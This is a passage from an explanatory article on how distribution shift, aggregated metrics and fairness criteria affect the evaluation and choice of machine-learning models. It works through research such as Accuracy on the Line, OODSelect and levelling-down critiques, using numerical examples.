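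Singh and colleagues' second case shows that a difference in how data are extracted can look like a change in mix. A model that predicts hospital readmissions lost 6.1 points when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that serves many poorer patients, and 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new patients. Their tests linked the loss to the number of emergency visits, finding changes both in that number and in its relation to readmission. But the two hospitals' data had been extracted in different ways. After they corrected this, changed inputs no longer caused a significant loss in any subgroup they detected.

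### When the right answers are late or missing

A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. Until then, an evaluator who knows the groups' new shares can calculate the 9.0-point effect of the mix in the worked example, but not the other 2.9 points, which depend on accuracies that nobody has measured yet.

More detailed data on the inputs don't remove this problem. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that the same labelled data from before a shift and unlabelled inputs from after it can be consistent with different accuracies, depending on the kind of shift.

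For example, suppose a spam filter flags every message that contains a link. Half of all messages are spam, and links appear in 90% of spam and 30% of legitimate mail. The filter is 80% accurate. At first 60% of messages contain links, but later only 36% do.

- If a message with a link is as likely to be spam as before (75%), and one without a link is as likely to be legitimate (87.5%), accuracy has *risen* to 83%.
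- If spam and legitimate mail contain links as often as before, spam must have fallen to 10% of messages, and accuracy has *fallen* to 72%.

The unlabelled messages look the same in both cases, but labelling a few would help a lot in telling the cases apart. Among messages with links, 75% are spam in the first case and 25% in the second, so someone who checked 20 of them would expect to find about 15 spam messages in the first case and about five in the second.

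Without new labels, the evaluator has to assume something about the shift. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the label frequencies and the inputs to change together if only a few features are involved. *ShapShift* (2026) attributes changes in a model's *predictions* to subgroups. Predictions are available immediately, but a change in them doesn't show whether accuracy has changed.

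Faulty data can violate these assumptions. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that predicts which users of a music service will cancel. Recorded listening may fall because users are listening less, which makes them more likely to cancel. It may also fall because the system failed to link users to their listening records and filled in zeros, which has no effect on whether they cancel.

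Leest and colleagues simulated both problems and estimated the model's F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of cancellations it finds with the share of its warnings that are correct. One method, reweighting, counts old users more heavily if they resemble current ones. Another, label transfer, pairs current users with old ones and uses the old users' labels for them, assuming that only the recorded values have changed.

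| Mean error in the estimated F1 score | Assume no change | Reweighting | Label transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Faulty records | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was right. When both problems occurred, assuming no change at all was better than either.

They use the system's own records, such as logs of failed links between tables, to reproduce each known fault in the old labelled data. They then reweight those data using only features the faults didn't affect. On the music data with simulated missing values, the average error in estimated accuracy was 13.5 points when they assumed no change, 4.9 with ordinary reweighting and 3.0 with the combined method. These results depend on the engineers having identified the faults correctly.

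The combined method still missed a sharp fall in one week of a 12-week illustration in which labels arrived 37 days late. The cancellation rate had nearly doubled since the week before, and the fall occurred even without the simulated faults. Leest and colleagues couldn't establish its cause.

The first labels to arrive can mislead too. Among recently issued loans, only those that ended early have a known outcome, and they may not be typical of the rest. Leest and colleagues limited their loan data to the first 24 months of the evaluation period to reduce this bias.

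## Does the model with the best average also serve small groups best?

Developers usually choose between models by their average accuracy on test data from the same source as the training data. This method also picks the best model for small groups if the model with the best average is the most accurate for them too. In 2021 a large study found that the models that are most accurate on data like their training data are usually the most accurate on new kinds of data. Later research found exceptions, some within data sets that had seemed to confirm the rule.

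### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on two kinds of data. Familiar data (in-distribution, or ID) came from the same source as the training data. Shifted data (out-of-distribution, or OOD) came from a different source, such as a later period or a different set of cameras. When they plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data, the models usually fell close to a rising straight line, a pattern called "accuracy on the line".

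The line is straight only on the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2, so a small gain near 100% moves a model further along the scale than the same gain near 50%.

The line often fit closely. On a remake of the ImageNet test set, it explained 99.6% of the variation between 219 models. On the satellite images described earlier, Miller and colleagues scored models on the shifted data by their accuracy in the worst region of the world, and the line still explained 98.4% of the variation between 162 models. For those images, choosing a model by its accuracy on familiar data would also have served the worst region well.

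Changing a network's size, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line, not off it. Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of how this can happen. Two classes of points form two round clouds in a space with d dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and pushes them in a random direction. Then, for any linear classifier trained without knowledge of that direction,

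probit accuracy on shifted data ≈ (α / γ) × probit accuracy on familiar data.

When d is large, a random direction is almost at right angles to what the classifier measures, so the push has little effect. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. But the relationship may not hold if someone picks the direction after looking at the classifiers.

Miller and colleagues concluded that, where the pattern holds, the best model for familiar data is also the best for shifted data. They included the condition because they had found exceptions. Among models that detected tumours in tissue images with 95% accuracy at familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%.

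Language models tend to follow the rule too. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) statistically removes the rule's effect to study what else different tests on shifted data have in common.

### Curves and reversals

In *Deconstructing Distributions*, Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) found individual images that better models were more likely to get wrong. They collected 1,000 of these, in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. As models improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on the collection fell by about 20 points. Accuracy also fell for a type of network that they hadn't used to choose the images. For networks pretrained on other data, accuracy on the collection rose with accuracy on CIFAR-10, as is usual.

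*Accuracy on the Curve* (Liang, Mao and colleagues, 2023) compared accuracy on majority and minority groups, using 500 models for each data set. When the training data contained a spurious correlation, as in Waterbirds, plotting the models' majority accuracy against their minority accuracy produced a curve. Along part of the curve, minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose, and along the rest both rose together. Without a spurious correlation, models with better average accuracy tended to do better on the minority too. The curve fits the earlier Waterbirds comparison, where standard training had higher average accuracy than group DRO but lower accuracy on the worst group.

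A spurious correlation doesn't always reverse the slope of the line. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images after adding a misleading link between region and label. The line still sloped upward, and it sloped downward only when they also corrupted many of the training labels and the models memorised the corrupted labels.

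Most of these reversals involved altered data or hand-picked images, though *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) had reported some on ordinary data. Many researchers took the rising line as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. They reasoned that models that owed their higher accuracy to a shortcut should do worse where the shortcut fails.

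### How OODSelect works

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that this reasoning overlooks what happens inside the shifted data. A rising line for the whole set can conceal a large subset for which the line falls. Their method, OODSelect, looks for such a subset without using any group labels:

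1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the familiar data, and measure each one's accuracy on familiar test data.
2. Run every model on every shifted example and record whether its answer is right.
3. Choose a subset size, S.
4. Search for S shifted examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on the familiar data.
5. Measure the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

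The correlation here is Pearson's, which is 1 if the models lie exactly on a rising line, −1 if they lie on a falling one and 0 if there is no linear trend. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the search gives each example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step to minimise

correlation(familiar accuracy, weighted shifted accuracy) + λ × (S − the sum of the weights)².

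The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size, and λ sets how strictly. Salaudeen and colleagues used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose between versions of the search, and the remaining 20% to calculate the final correlations.

### What the search found

Salaudeen and colleagues trained 1,800 models on four public collections of chest X-rays to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection, from a single institution. Across models, the correlation between familiar and shifted accuracy was 0.86 on all 71,433 shifted images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 (77%).

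In the wildlife data, models trained on automatic-camera pictures from three locations had to name the animals at a fourth. The correlation was 0.89 on all 6,122 pictures and −0.40 on a subset of 1,500. In PACS, models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise sketches. There, the search found a negative correlation only in much smaller subsets. The correlation was −0.30 on 250 of the 3,929 sketches and −0.22 on 500, but about zero on 750.

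For each data set, the table gives the largest subset Salaudeen and colleagues tried that had a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, so a few unusual models can't dominate it.

| Shifted data | Models trained | Largest such subset | Correlation, all data | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
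| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 710 | 25,000 of 52,823 (47%) | 0.98 | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour images, hospital 5 | 944 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | 0.80 | −0.62 | 0.28 |
| Everyday objects (VLCS) | 4,200 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | 0.95 | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tumour images, hospital 4 | 944 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | 0.99 | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife | 2,980 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | 0.89 | −0.40 | −0.54 |
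| Sketches (PACS) | 2,804 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The X-ray figure of −0.60 comes from the paper's main chart, while its full list of results gives −0.46 for the same subset size. The difference is about one standard error, and both figures are negative. For smaller X-ray subsets of 10,000 to 30,000 images, the correlation ranges from −0.97 to −0.99.

Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that outliers don't explain their results. That seems right for the X-rays, the comments and the wildlife. But the rank correlation in these subsets is positive for the sketches and hospital 5, so the evidence of a reversal there is weak.

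### Can a search always find a bad subset?

One objection is that 71,433 images have so many possible subsets that a search is bound to find one where the better models do worse. This is a serious problem for the models used in the search, because even if their mistakes were random, the search could pick out images that the better models happened to get wrong.

Salaudeen and colleagues have a good answer in their test on separate models. If the search had only exploited chance mistakes, the negative correlation should have disappeared in models it had never used, but it didn't. They also separated whole families of networks, so that no family used in the search appeared in the final test. This changed the strength of the X-ray correlation but didn't alter their conclusions.

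Two other controls rule out simpler explanations. Random subsets of 55,000 X-rays had a correlation of 0.84, so taking a smaller sample doesn't cause the reversal. The 55,000 images that the models got wrong most often also had a correlation of 0.84, so difficulty doesn't cause it either. (Difficulty may play some part in smaller subsets. Among the hardest 7,500 X-rays the correlation was −0.44, compared with −0.98 for the 7,500 that OODSelect chose.)

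Wrong labels are harder to rule out. If an X-ray's label is wrong, a better model is more likely to give the true answer and be marked wrong. Kaplun and colleagues guarded against this by keeping only images whose labels matched the predictions of a separate, strong model. Salaudeen and colleagues rely on the comparison with the hardest examples, which would not detect a wrong label that weak models often match by luck.

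Another result from Salaudeen and colleagues is some evidence against wrong labels being the main cause. They tested models that match images with text and hadn't been specifically trained on these tasks. On the selected subsets, the correlations for these models were all positive, ranging from 0.62 for VLCS to 1.00 for the tumour images, with 0.94 for the X-rays. If most of the selected labels were wrong, the better of these models should have done worse on them too. The reversal therefore seems to depend on what models learn from their training data. Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove such models resist spurious correlations, because the familiar and shifted data may both be new to the models, or the models may have seen both in training.

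None of these controls holds out images. The final test uses new models but the same selected images, so it can't show whether a new patient at the hospital belongs in the subset. A stronger test would use some of the images to find a feature that marks the subset, then check whether better models also do worse on other images with that feature.

### Do the subsets match recognisable groups?

The X-rays include patient information, so Salaudeen and colleagues could check who was in the subset. They report that better models did worse on patients with pleural conditions (which affect the lining around the lungs) or an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart or central chest cavity). Their evidence is that 68% of the selected images have a pleural label, compared with 61% of all the shifted images. They also found statistically significant differences in sex, race and the presence of medical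 devices.

About a third of the selected images lack the pleural label, and most of the images in the full set have it, so a seven-point difference doesn't make the subset a group of pleural patients. With so many images, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Scoring every model on all the pleural images would be more informative, because it would show whether the correlation is negative there.

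In the wildlife examples that Salaudeen and colleagues show, the selected bobcats are partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while those left out are centered and in daylight. For data sets without such clues, they asked AI models to describe what set the selected images apart. The answers included "extreme weather conditions" for the sketches and "x-ray or radiographic" for everyday objects. The researchers acknowledge that this method isn't reliable.

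They also point out that subsets of different sizes, which they chose separately, overlap more than chance would explain. This overlap shows that the search is consistent, but the images may still share nothing a doctor would recognise. Some shortcuts may be impossible to describe in words. A hospital that wants to protect a particular group of patients will usually need labels for that group or another way to search for failures. OODSelect needs correct answers for the shifted data and hundreds of trained models.

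### What a negative correlation means for a patient

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the paper's co-authors, as saying that the model with the best average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The study doesn't show that the X-ray model with the best average is the worst choice for each patient in that 6-75 percent.

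The percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, from the sketches to the X-rays. A correlation describes a trend across many models, and the single best model may not follow it. If the two accuracies have a joint normal distribution with correlation r, and r is negative, take two models at random. The chance that the better one on familiar data does worse on the subset is

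1/2 + arcsin(|r|) / π, with the angle in radians.

If the correlation between average accuracy and subset accuracy is −0.3, the model with the better average would still do better on the subset in 40% of pairs. At a correlation of −0.60, it would do so in 30%.

A subset's accuracy is also an average, so the 55,000 X-rays can include many that better models are *more* likely to get right, as long as the ones they are more likely to get wrong outweigh them. When Salaudeen and colleagues enlarged the subset to 60,000 images, the correlation rose to −0.02, and at 65,000 it was 0.46. So 55,000 is roughly the most images the search could include before the negative correlation disappeared, not the number of patients the best model harms.

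Correlation doesn't measure the size of a loss either. In an invented example, a stronger model gets 71% of the subset right and a weaker one gets 72%. On the remaining 23% of the images, the stronger model gets 92.7% right and the weaker one 63.3%. Overall, the stronger model is right for 76% of patients and the weaker one for 70%. For every 100 patients, a hospital that switched to the weaker model would gain less than one correct answer in the subset and lose almost seven among the rest.

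Salaudeen and colleagues write in the full paper that the overall rising line is "often" a result of pooling different examples, but in the abstract published by NeurIPS they write only that it "can be". Even the weaker claim is a good reason not to assume that the model with the best average is best for everyone. A hospital choosing between a few good models still has to compare them on its own patients, because a trend across 1,800 models, many of them much weaker, may not hold among those few.

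## When is a gap between groups unfair?

A hospital that tests several models on its own patients may find that one is best on average and another is best for a rare group. The choice between them depends on what the hospital owes each group, so more testing won't settle it. Suppose three models have the accuracies below, and the rare group is 10% of patients.

| Accuracy (%) | Common group | Rare group | Average | Gap |
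|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96 | 60 | 92.4 | 36 |
| Model B | 90 | 80 | 89.0 | 10 |
| Model C | 78 | 78 | 78.0 | 0 |

Someone who wants the most correct answers chooses A, and someone who puts the worst-off group first chooses B. Someone who cares only about equal accuracy chooses C, even though it is worse than B for both groups.

### The average or the worst-off group

The argument for using average accuracy is that it counts every patient equally. For every 1,000 patients, model A gives 34 more correct answers than model B. The economist John Harsanyi defended averages with a thought experiment in which a person has an equal chance of being anyone in society. Such a person would be more likely to get a correct answer from model A than from model B.

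However, Harsanyi averaged people's welfare, not correct answers. An error might harm patients in the rare group more, for example because they find it harder to get a second opinion. With these numbers, model B produces higher average welfare if a correct answer is worth more than 2.7 times as much to a patient in the rare group as to other patients. Prioritarians reach a similar result because they hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) presents prioritarianism as a way to favour the poorest without ignoring everyone else.

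A problem with choosing by average accuracy is that the accuracy a patient gets depends on how many similar patients there are, because model A is ahead only while the rare group is less than about 23% of patients. Model B is the best for the worst-off group whatever the mix of patients.

The philosopher John Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society, a rule he called the difference principle. Minimax fairness applies the same idea to models by choosing the one with the lowest error in its worst group, which is also roughly what group DRO aims for in training. Rawls described the worst-off in terms of a typical member of a social class, as Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024) note in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, so his principle suits group averages fairly well. But he was writing about a society's basic institutions, and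 the group that a particular model serves worst may be well off in other ways, which would weaken its claim to priority.

Critics of Rawls also object that his rule is too cautious. A fourth model with 80.1% accuracy in both groups would beat model B on worst-group accuracy, even though it would be a tenth of a percentage point more accurate for the rare group and almost ten points less accurate for the common one.

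### Equal error rates

The case for equal error rates starts from the idea, argued by Matthias Kuppler and colleagues, that there is no obvious reason why some people should need or deserve a higher chance of a wrong prediction. Unequal error rates can also do social harm if people learn that a public service works worse for them.

Anyone who wants equality between groups has to decide which measure to equalise. Equal accuracy isn't enough if one group's errors are mostly missed cancers and the other's are mostly unnecessary scans. Equal opportunity requires equal recall, the share of true cases that the model finds. Equalised odds requires equal recall and equal false positive rates. Demographic parity requires the model to give positive decisions, such as loan approvals, to the same share of each group.

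Equality can also be a poor goal when a resource is scarce. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of ten people who each need five units of food to survive but have only 40 units between them. If everyone gets four, everyone dies, but an unequal division could save eight people.

Hertweck and colleagues still see a use for comparing groups. In their view, a theory of justice describes what each *individual* should receive, and real systems always fall short of it. If the ideal is that every patient with cancer gets a scan, for example, comparing recall shows whether patients in one group are missed more often. An evaluator can make this comparison without believing that equality is the ideal, but still needs a rule for judging the shortfalls. If the rule is that shortfalls must be equal across groups, model C passes and model B fails.

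### The levelling-down objection

Model C shows the problem philosophers call levelling down, which is achieving equality by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone else. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that many fairness methods do this.

They imagine a system that predicts lung cancer and has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Its developers first change some uncertain predictions for Black patients from low risk to high risk. This finds more cancers but causes more false alarms, which is worthwhile when a missed cancer is much worse than an extra scan. At some point, further changes would cause too many false alarms. The developers can still narrow the gap by changing some white patients' predictions from high risk to low risk, but then the system misses more cancers in white patients and finds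 no more in Black patients.

Developers can do this unintentionally. A rule requiring equal recall doesn't specify how high recall should be, so developers usually choose the most accurate model that satisfies the rule. Changing an uncertain prediction lowers accuracy only slightly, because the prediction was nearly as likely to be wrong as right. Closing the gap with the least loss of accuracy therefore means changing uncertain predictions in both groups, which raises recall in one and lowers it in the other.

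Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The methods narrowed the gaps between men and women by improving the chosen measure for one sex and worsening it for the other. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show the losses were avoidable. A developer who sees only the size of the gap would miss the losses, which is a good reason to report each group's figure.

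Some researchers propose setting a minimum for every group instead of requiring equality. On a data set of people's incomes, they raised the minimum share of positive predictions step by step. The women's share rose until it matched the men's, and then both rose together. With ordinary demographic parity, the men's share fell. For the same degree of equality, a minimum usually lowers accuracy more than demographic parity does, because the developers have to change predictions that the model was more confident about. The extra positive predictions aren't always a benefit. If they are loan approvals, for example, some will go to people who can't repay.

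We can require a minimum and still care about equality. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) combines equality with a separate baseline for each group, which prevents closing the gap by making the better-off group worse off.

### Replies to the objection

Most egalitarians can accept the objection without giving up their view. They value equality alongside other things, such as health, so they can say that model C is better than B in one respect and worse overall. The objection succeeds only against strict egalitarians, who value nothing but equality. It is still a serious problem for a developer who uses equality as the only test of fairness.

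Levelling down may also be fair when it removes an unjustified advantage. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of US colleges that spend far more on prestigious men's sports than on women's. A college may not be able to afford to fund everyone at the men's level, so a fair baseline could be lower than what the men get now. This argument works less well for cancer detection, because finding a white patient's cancer doesn't usually prevent the hospital from finding a Black patient's.

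A third reply is that levelling down can be a temporary protest. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing any marriage licences while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian people saw this as support. Similarly, a developer could hold back a model's performance for its largest group of customers until the model worked acceptably for everyone. But levelling down can also express contempt, as when Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them.

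The levelling-down objection is weakest when a model rations something. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (Goethals, Delaney and colleagues, including Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) considers cases where the number of positive decisions is fixed, such as when a hospital has a limited number of scans. Suppose the hospital uses all its scans and finds 80% of cancers in one group and 60% in another. It can raise the lower figure only by moving scans from the first group to the second. Each move helps the worse-off group until the figures are equal, so giving that group priority leads to equality. It would still be levelling down if the hospital left scans unused to close the gap.

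The proof assumes that more scans always increase the share of a group's cancers that the hospital finds. The harm to everyone else is limited when the worse-off group is small. If 10 of 1,000 patients belong to that group, the hospital needs to move at most 10 scans to them, and each move causes it to miss at most one cancer it would otherwise have found. If 100 of the patients have cancer, overall recall falls by at most 10 percentage points.

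### When badly served users leave

So far the groups have stayed the same size. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied what happens if people stop using a system that serves them badly. In their model, the expected number of users in group k changes from one round to the next by the rule

next round's users = this round's users × ν(L_k) + b_k.

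Here L_k is the group's average loss, b_k is its number of new users per round, and ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as the loss rises. In the simplest case, the share who leave equals the error rate. Each group's size then approaches b_k divided by the group's error rate, where arrivals balance departures.

Suppose the three models from the first table are speech recognisers, and each round brings 900 new users from the common group and 100 from the rare one. If nobody retrains the models, the numbers settle as follows.

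| | Common users | Rare users | Rare share | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 22,500 | 250 | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Model B | 9,000 | 500 | 5.3% | 89.5% |
| Model C | 4,091 | 455 | 10.0% | 78.0% |

Model A's average rises from 92.4% to 95.6% although it hasn't become more accurate for anyone. Its lead over model B grows from 3.4 points to 6.1, so a company that compares the models on its remaining users has even less reason to switch.

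Retraining can make this worse, because standard training gives less weight to a smaller group. If the rare group's accuracy fell from 60% to 50% and the common group's rose from 96% to 96.5%, the average would eventually reach 96.1%. The company would see its average accuracy improve steadily while the rare group got worse service and more of its members left.

Hashimoto and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the groups start out equal in size and accuracy. In one of their examples, the model must give the same number to everyone, but the right answer is −1 for one group and 1 for the other. The loss is the squared distance from the right answer, and the share of users who stay is e^(−loss). With equal groups, standard training chooses 0, so each group has a loss of 1.

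If one group grows by a small fraction d and the other shrinks by d, the best single answer moves from 0 to d. The larger group's loss falls to about 1 − 2d, so about 2d more of its users stay. With its existing lead of d, the group is then about 3d above its usual number of returning users. New arrivals dilute this lead to 3d/e, or about 1.10d. The lead therefore grows by about 10% per round, and the initial balance doesn't last. In general, equal groups become unequal in size if improving the model for one harms the other enough and users react strongly enough to errors.

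In a simulation with two equal groups, a classifier trained in the standard way was at first accurate for both. Small chance differences then built up, and in most runs one group's accuracy fell quickly after about 300 rounds. Training against the worst case, without group labels, kept the minority's accuracy at about 80%.

Hashimoto and colleagues also asked 1,000 paid participants for feedback on autocomplete systems. Each participant retyped ten tweets in either African-American English or standard American English, then rated the system and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate how the user groups would change. With robust training, median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and retention rose from 70% to 85%. The figures for the standard American English tweets were slightly lower. This is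 some evidence that people's willingness to stay depends on the training method, but it is weaker evidence about a real service, because participants were assigned a dialect and nobody observed them leaving.

*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) shows that a group can shrink under two fairness rules, equal opportunity and demographic parity, if its members leave because of errors that the rule doesn't equalise. Equal loss keeps the groups' shares in line with their arrivals, but a stable share can be a misleading goal. In the table, model C preserves the rare group's 10% share, yet model B keeps more of that group's members.

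The feedback loop also requires that people can leave. People in a police database or under a welfare investigation can't, so their numbers don't fall in this way when a model treats them badly.

### The best possible predictor also has gaps

Accuracy can differ between groups even when no one could have built a better model. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) study the best possible predictor, which gives the true probability of an outcome for people with given features. They show that its accuracy will usually differ between groups, even with unlimited, representative data.

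Suppose a model predicts disease from a single test result. People with a clear result have a 5% chance of disease, and people with a borderline result have a 40% chance, whichever group they belong to. The most accurate prediction for everyone is "healthy", which is right for 95% of people with clear results and 60% of those with borderline ones. In a group where 10% of results are borderline, accuracy is 91.5%. In a group where half are borderline, it is 77.5%. No model with only this test result can be more accurate in either group, so the only way to equalise accuracy is to make predictions less accurate for the first group.

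This is covariate shift, here *between groups* instead of between training and use.

Under label shift, a disease is more common in one group but has the same symptoms in both. Suppose a model finds 80% of disease cases and correctly clears 95% of healthy people in both groups. If half of one group has the disease, accuracy there is 87.5% and 94% of the model's warnings are correct. If 10% of the other group has it, accuracy is 93.5% but only 64% of the warnings are correct. The model satisfies equalised odds because its error rates are the same in both groups, but an auditor could still report lower accuracy in the first group and less reliable warnings in the second.

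If the developers tell the model which group a person belongs to, the best predictor will account for the difference in disease rates by estimating a higher risk for someone in the first group than for someone in the second with the same symptoms. Its risk estimates then become correct for both groups, but it generally stops satisfying equalised odds.

Pfohl and colleagues therefore suggest comparing groups after controlling for a variable that might explain the gap. The right variable depends on how the groups differ.

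| Difference between groups | What the groups share | Variable that can explain the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Chance of the outcome for given features | Features |
| Label shift | Features of people with a given outcome | Outcome, if the model doesn't use group membership |
| Outcome shift | Frequency of the features | Predicted risk, if it is the best possible for each group |
| Presentation shift | Frequency of the outcome | Predicted risk, if it is the best possible for each group |

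To apply a control, the evaluator reweights the whole population to match one group and then calculates

unexplained gap = the group's actual performance − the reweighted population's performance.

The evaluator weights each person in proportion to the probability that someone with their value of the control variable belongs to the group. In the test-result example, the evaluator would reweight the population so that half the results were borderline. The model's accuracy on the reweighted population would then be 77.5%, the same as on the second group, so the unexplained gap would be zero.

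A model can perform poorly and still have an unexplained gap of zero. Suppose a badly trained model gets only 50% of borderline cases right. Accuracy falls to 72.5% in both the second group and the reweighted population, so the gap is still zero. The control hides five points of avoidable error because the model makes the same mistake in both groups. Controlling for predicted risk can also miss serious problems in a poor model.

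Pfohl and colleagues tried the controls on census data from California, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. Differences in features explained a good deal of the gaps in predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000. They generally didn't explain the gaps in predicting who had public health insurance, where knowing a person's group improved predictions for nearly every group. The same features seem to relate differently to having public insurance in different groups, so a model that ignores group membership loses useful information.

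A gap can be unfair even when we can explain it. One group may have more borderline results because its members live in worse conditions or get worse medical care. The hospital can't fix this by reweighting its data, but it might be able to offer the group a better test.

### What selection bias does to an audit

These comparisons assume that the data represent the people on whom the model will be used. Selection bias can make both the model and its audit wrong in the same way.

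Suppose that in each of two groups, 30% of people with certain features have a disease. Hospital records include 80% of the healthy people in each group. They include 50% of the sick people in the first group but 25% in the second, perhaps because fewer people in that group can get treatment. (Pfohl and colleagues use these inclusion rates in a simulation, and the 30% is invented.) Among the people in the records, 21% of the first group and 12% of the second have the disease.

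The best predictor for these records estimates a risk of 21% for the first group and 12% for the second. Both estimates appear exactly right in an audit that uses the same records, but the model underestimates risk by 9 points in the first group and 18 in the second. No check that uses only the recorded data will reveal this error, because the same patients are missing from the audit.

The effect depends on what determines who enters the data:

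- If only the features or group membership matter, the best predictor that uses both remains correct for the full population, though its average accuracy may change.
- If only the outcome matters, its risk estimates will be wrong, but a given estimate will still mean the same risk in every group.
- If the outcome matters together with the group or the features, a given estimate may mean different risks in different groups.

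An auditor therefore needs outside evidence about who is missing from the data. Amsterdam's welfare model may have had this problem, since its training data covered only people the city had chosen to investigate.

### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

Developers often measure how much performance a model loses under a fairness rule by comparing it with a model trained the standard way. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, argue that this comparison can mislead if the mix of groups in the training data differs from the mix in use. Standard training then gives the groups the wrong weights for the population that will use the model. The fairness rule may happen to correct some of this error, and developers may credit fairness with an improvement that came from better weights.

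They define the true price as the lowest error that any fair model can reach, minus the lowest error that any model can reach, both under the mix in use. To estimate it, they first correct the standard model's weights. Using the target mix exactly would put a lot of weight on a few examples from the rare group, which makes the result depend heavily on chance. They therefore compromise:

weight on the rare group = (1 − γ) × its share in use + γ × its share in training.

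The developers choose γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, by testing different values on data held out from training. Gamma should be larger when the rare group has few examples or when the groups need similar models.

Asiaee and Aryan tested this on income data in which women were 5% of the 1,000 training examples and 50% of the test cases. The fairness rule was demographic parity.

| Model | Accuracy on the balanced test |
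|---|---|
| Standard training | 74.8% |
| Standard training with corrected weights | 77.5% |
| Demographic parity | 76.2% |

Fairness seems to add 1.4 points of accuracy when compared with the uncorrected model, but it lowers accuracy by 1.3 points when compared with the corrected one. The unrepresentative mix had hidden this loss. Developers could also overstate the loss, for instance by comparing a well-weighted standard model with a fair model trained on the wrong mix.

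The 74.8% figure is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments on the same data. Women were 1% of the 1,000 training examples in that experiment, yet standard training reached 82.3% on a balanced test, and correcting the weights added only 0.1 points. In another test, where women were 30% of the training data, correcting the weights in both models raised the measured loss of accuracy from 4.1 points to 4.5. The general argument is sound, but these results suggest that the training mix often has only a small effect on that loss.

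The method assumes that developers know which group each person belongs to and the mix of groups among users, and that the cases within each group stay the same. The proofs also require fairly simple models, such as logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, so they don't cover neural networks. A company whose badly served users have already left must also choose whether to target the mix of groups among its current users or among the people it could serve. That choice affects how much average accuracy it loses by making the model fairer.

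## Which metric should be used when the groups are known?

A developer who knows the groups can report results for each one. But to choose between models, the developer usually needs a single figure, and the model selected can depend on which figure is used.

### Two models, eight scores

Suppose two models, D and E, screen patients for a disease that affects 20% of people in every group. The developer expects 90% of patients to come from a common group and 10% from a rare one. An evaluator tests each model on 1,000 people from each group.

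| | Sick, found | Sick, missed | Healthy, false alarm | Healthy, cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D, common group | 190 | 10 | 30 | 770 | 96% |
| Model D, rare group | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 | 80% |
| Model E, common group | 150 | 50 | 50 | 750 | 90% |
| Model E, rare group | 130 | 70 | 80 | 720 | 85% |

Both models attach a risk estimate to each warning. Model D uses the patient's group and gives a risk of 86% in the common group and 50% in the rare one. Model E always gives 75%. A model is calibrated if its estimates match the actual rates of illness, so that 75% of the people with an estimate of 75% are sick.

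| Metric | Question it answers | Model D | Model E | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
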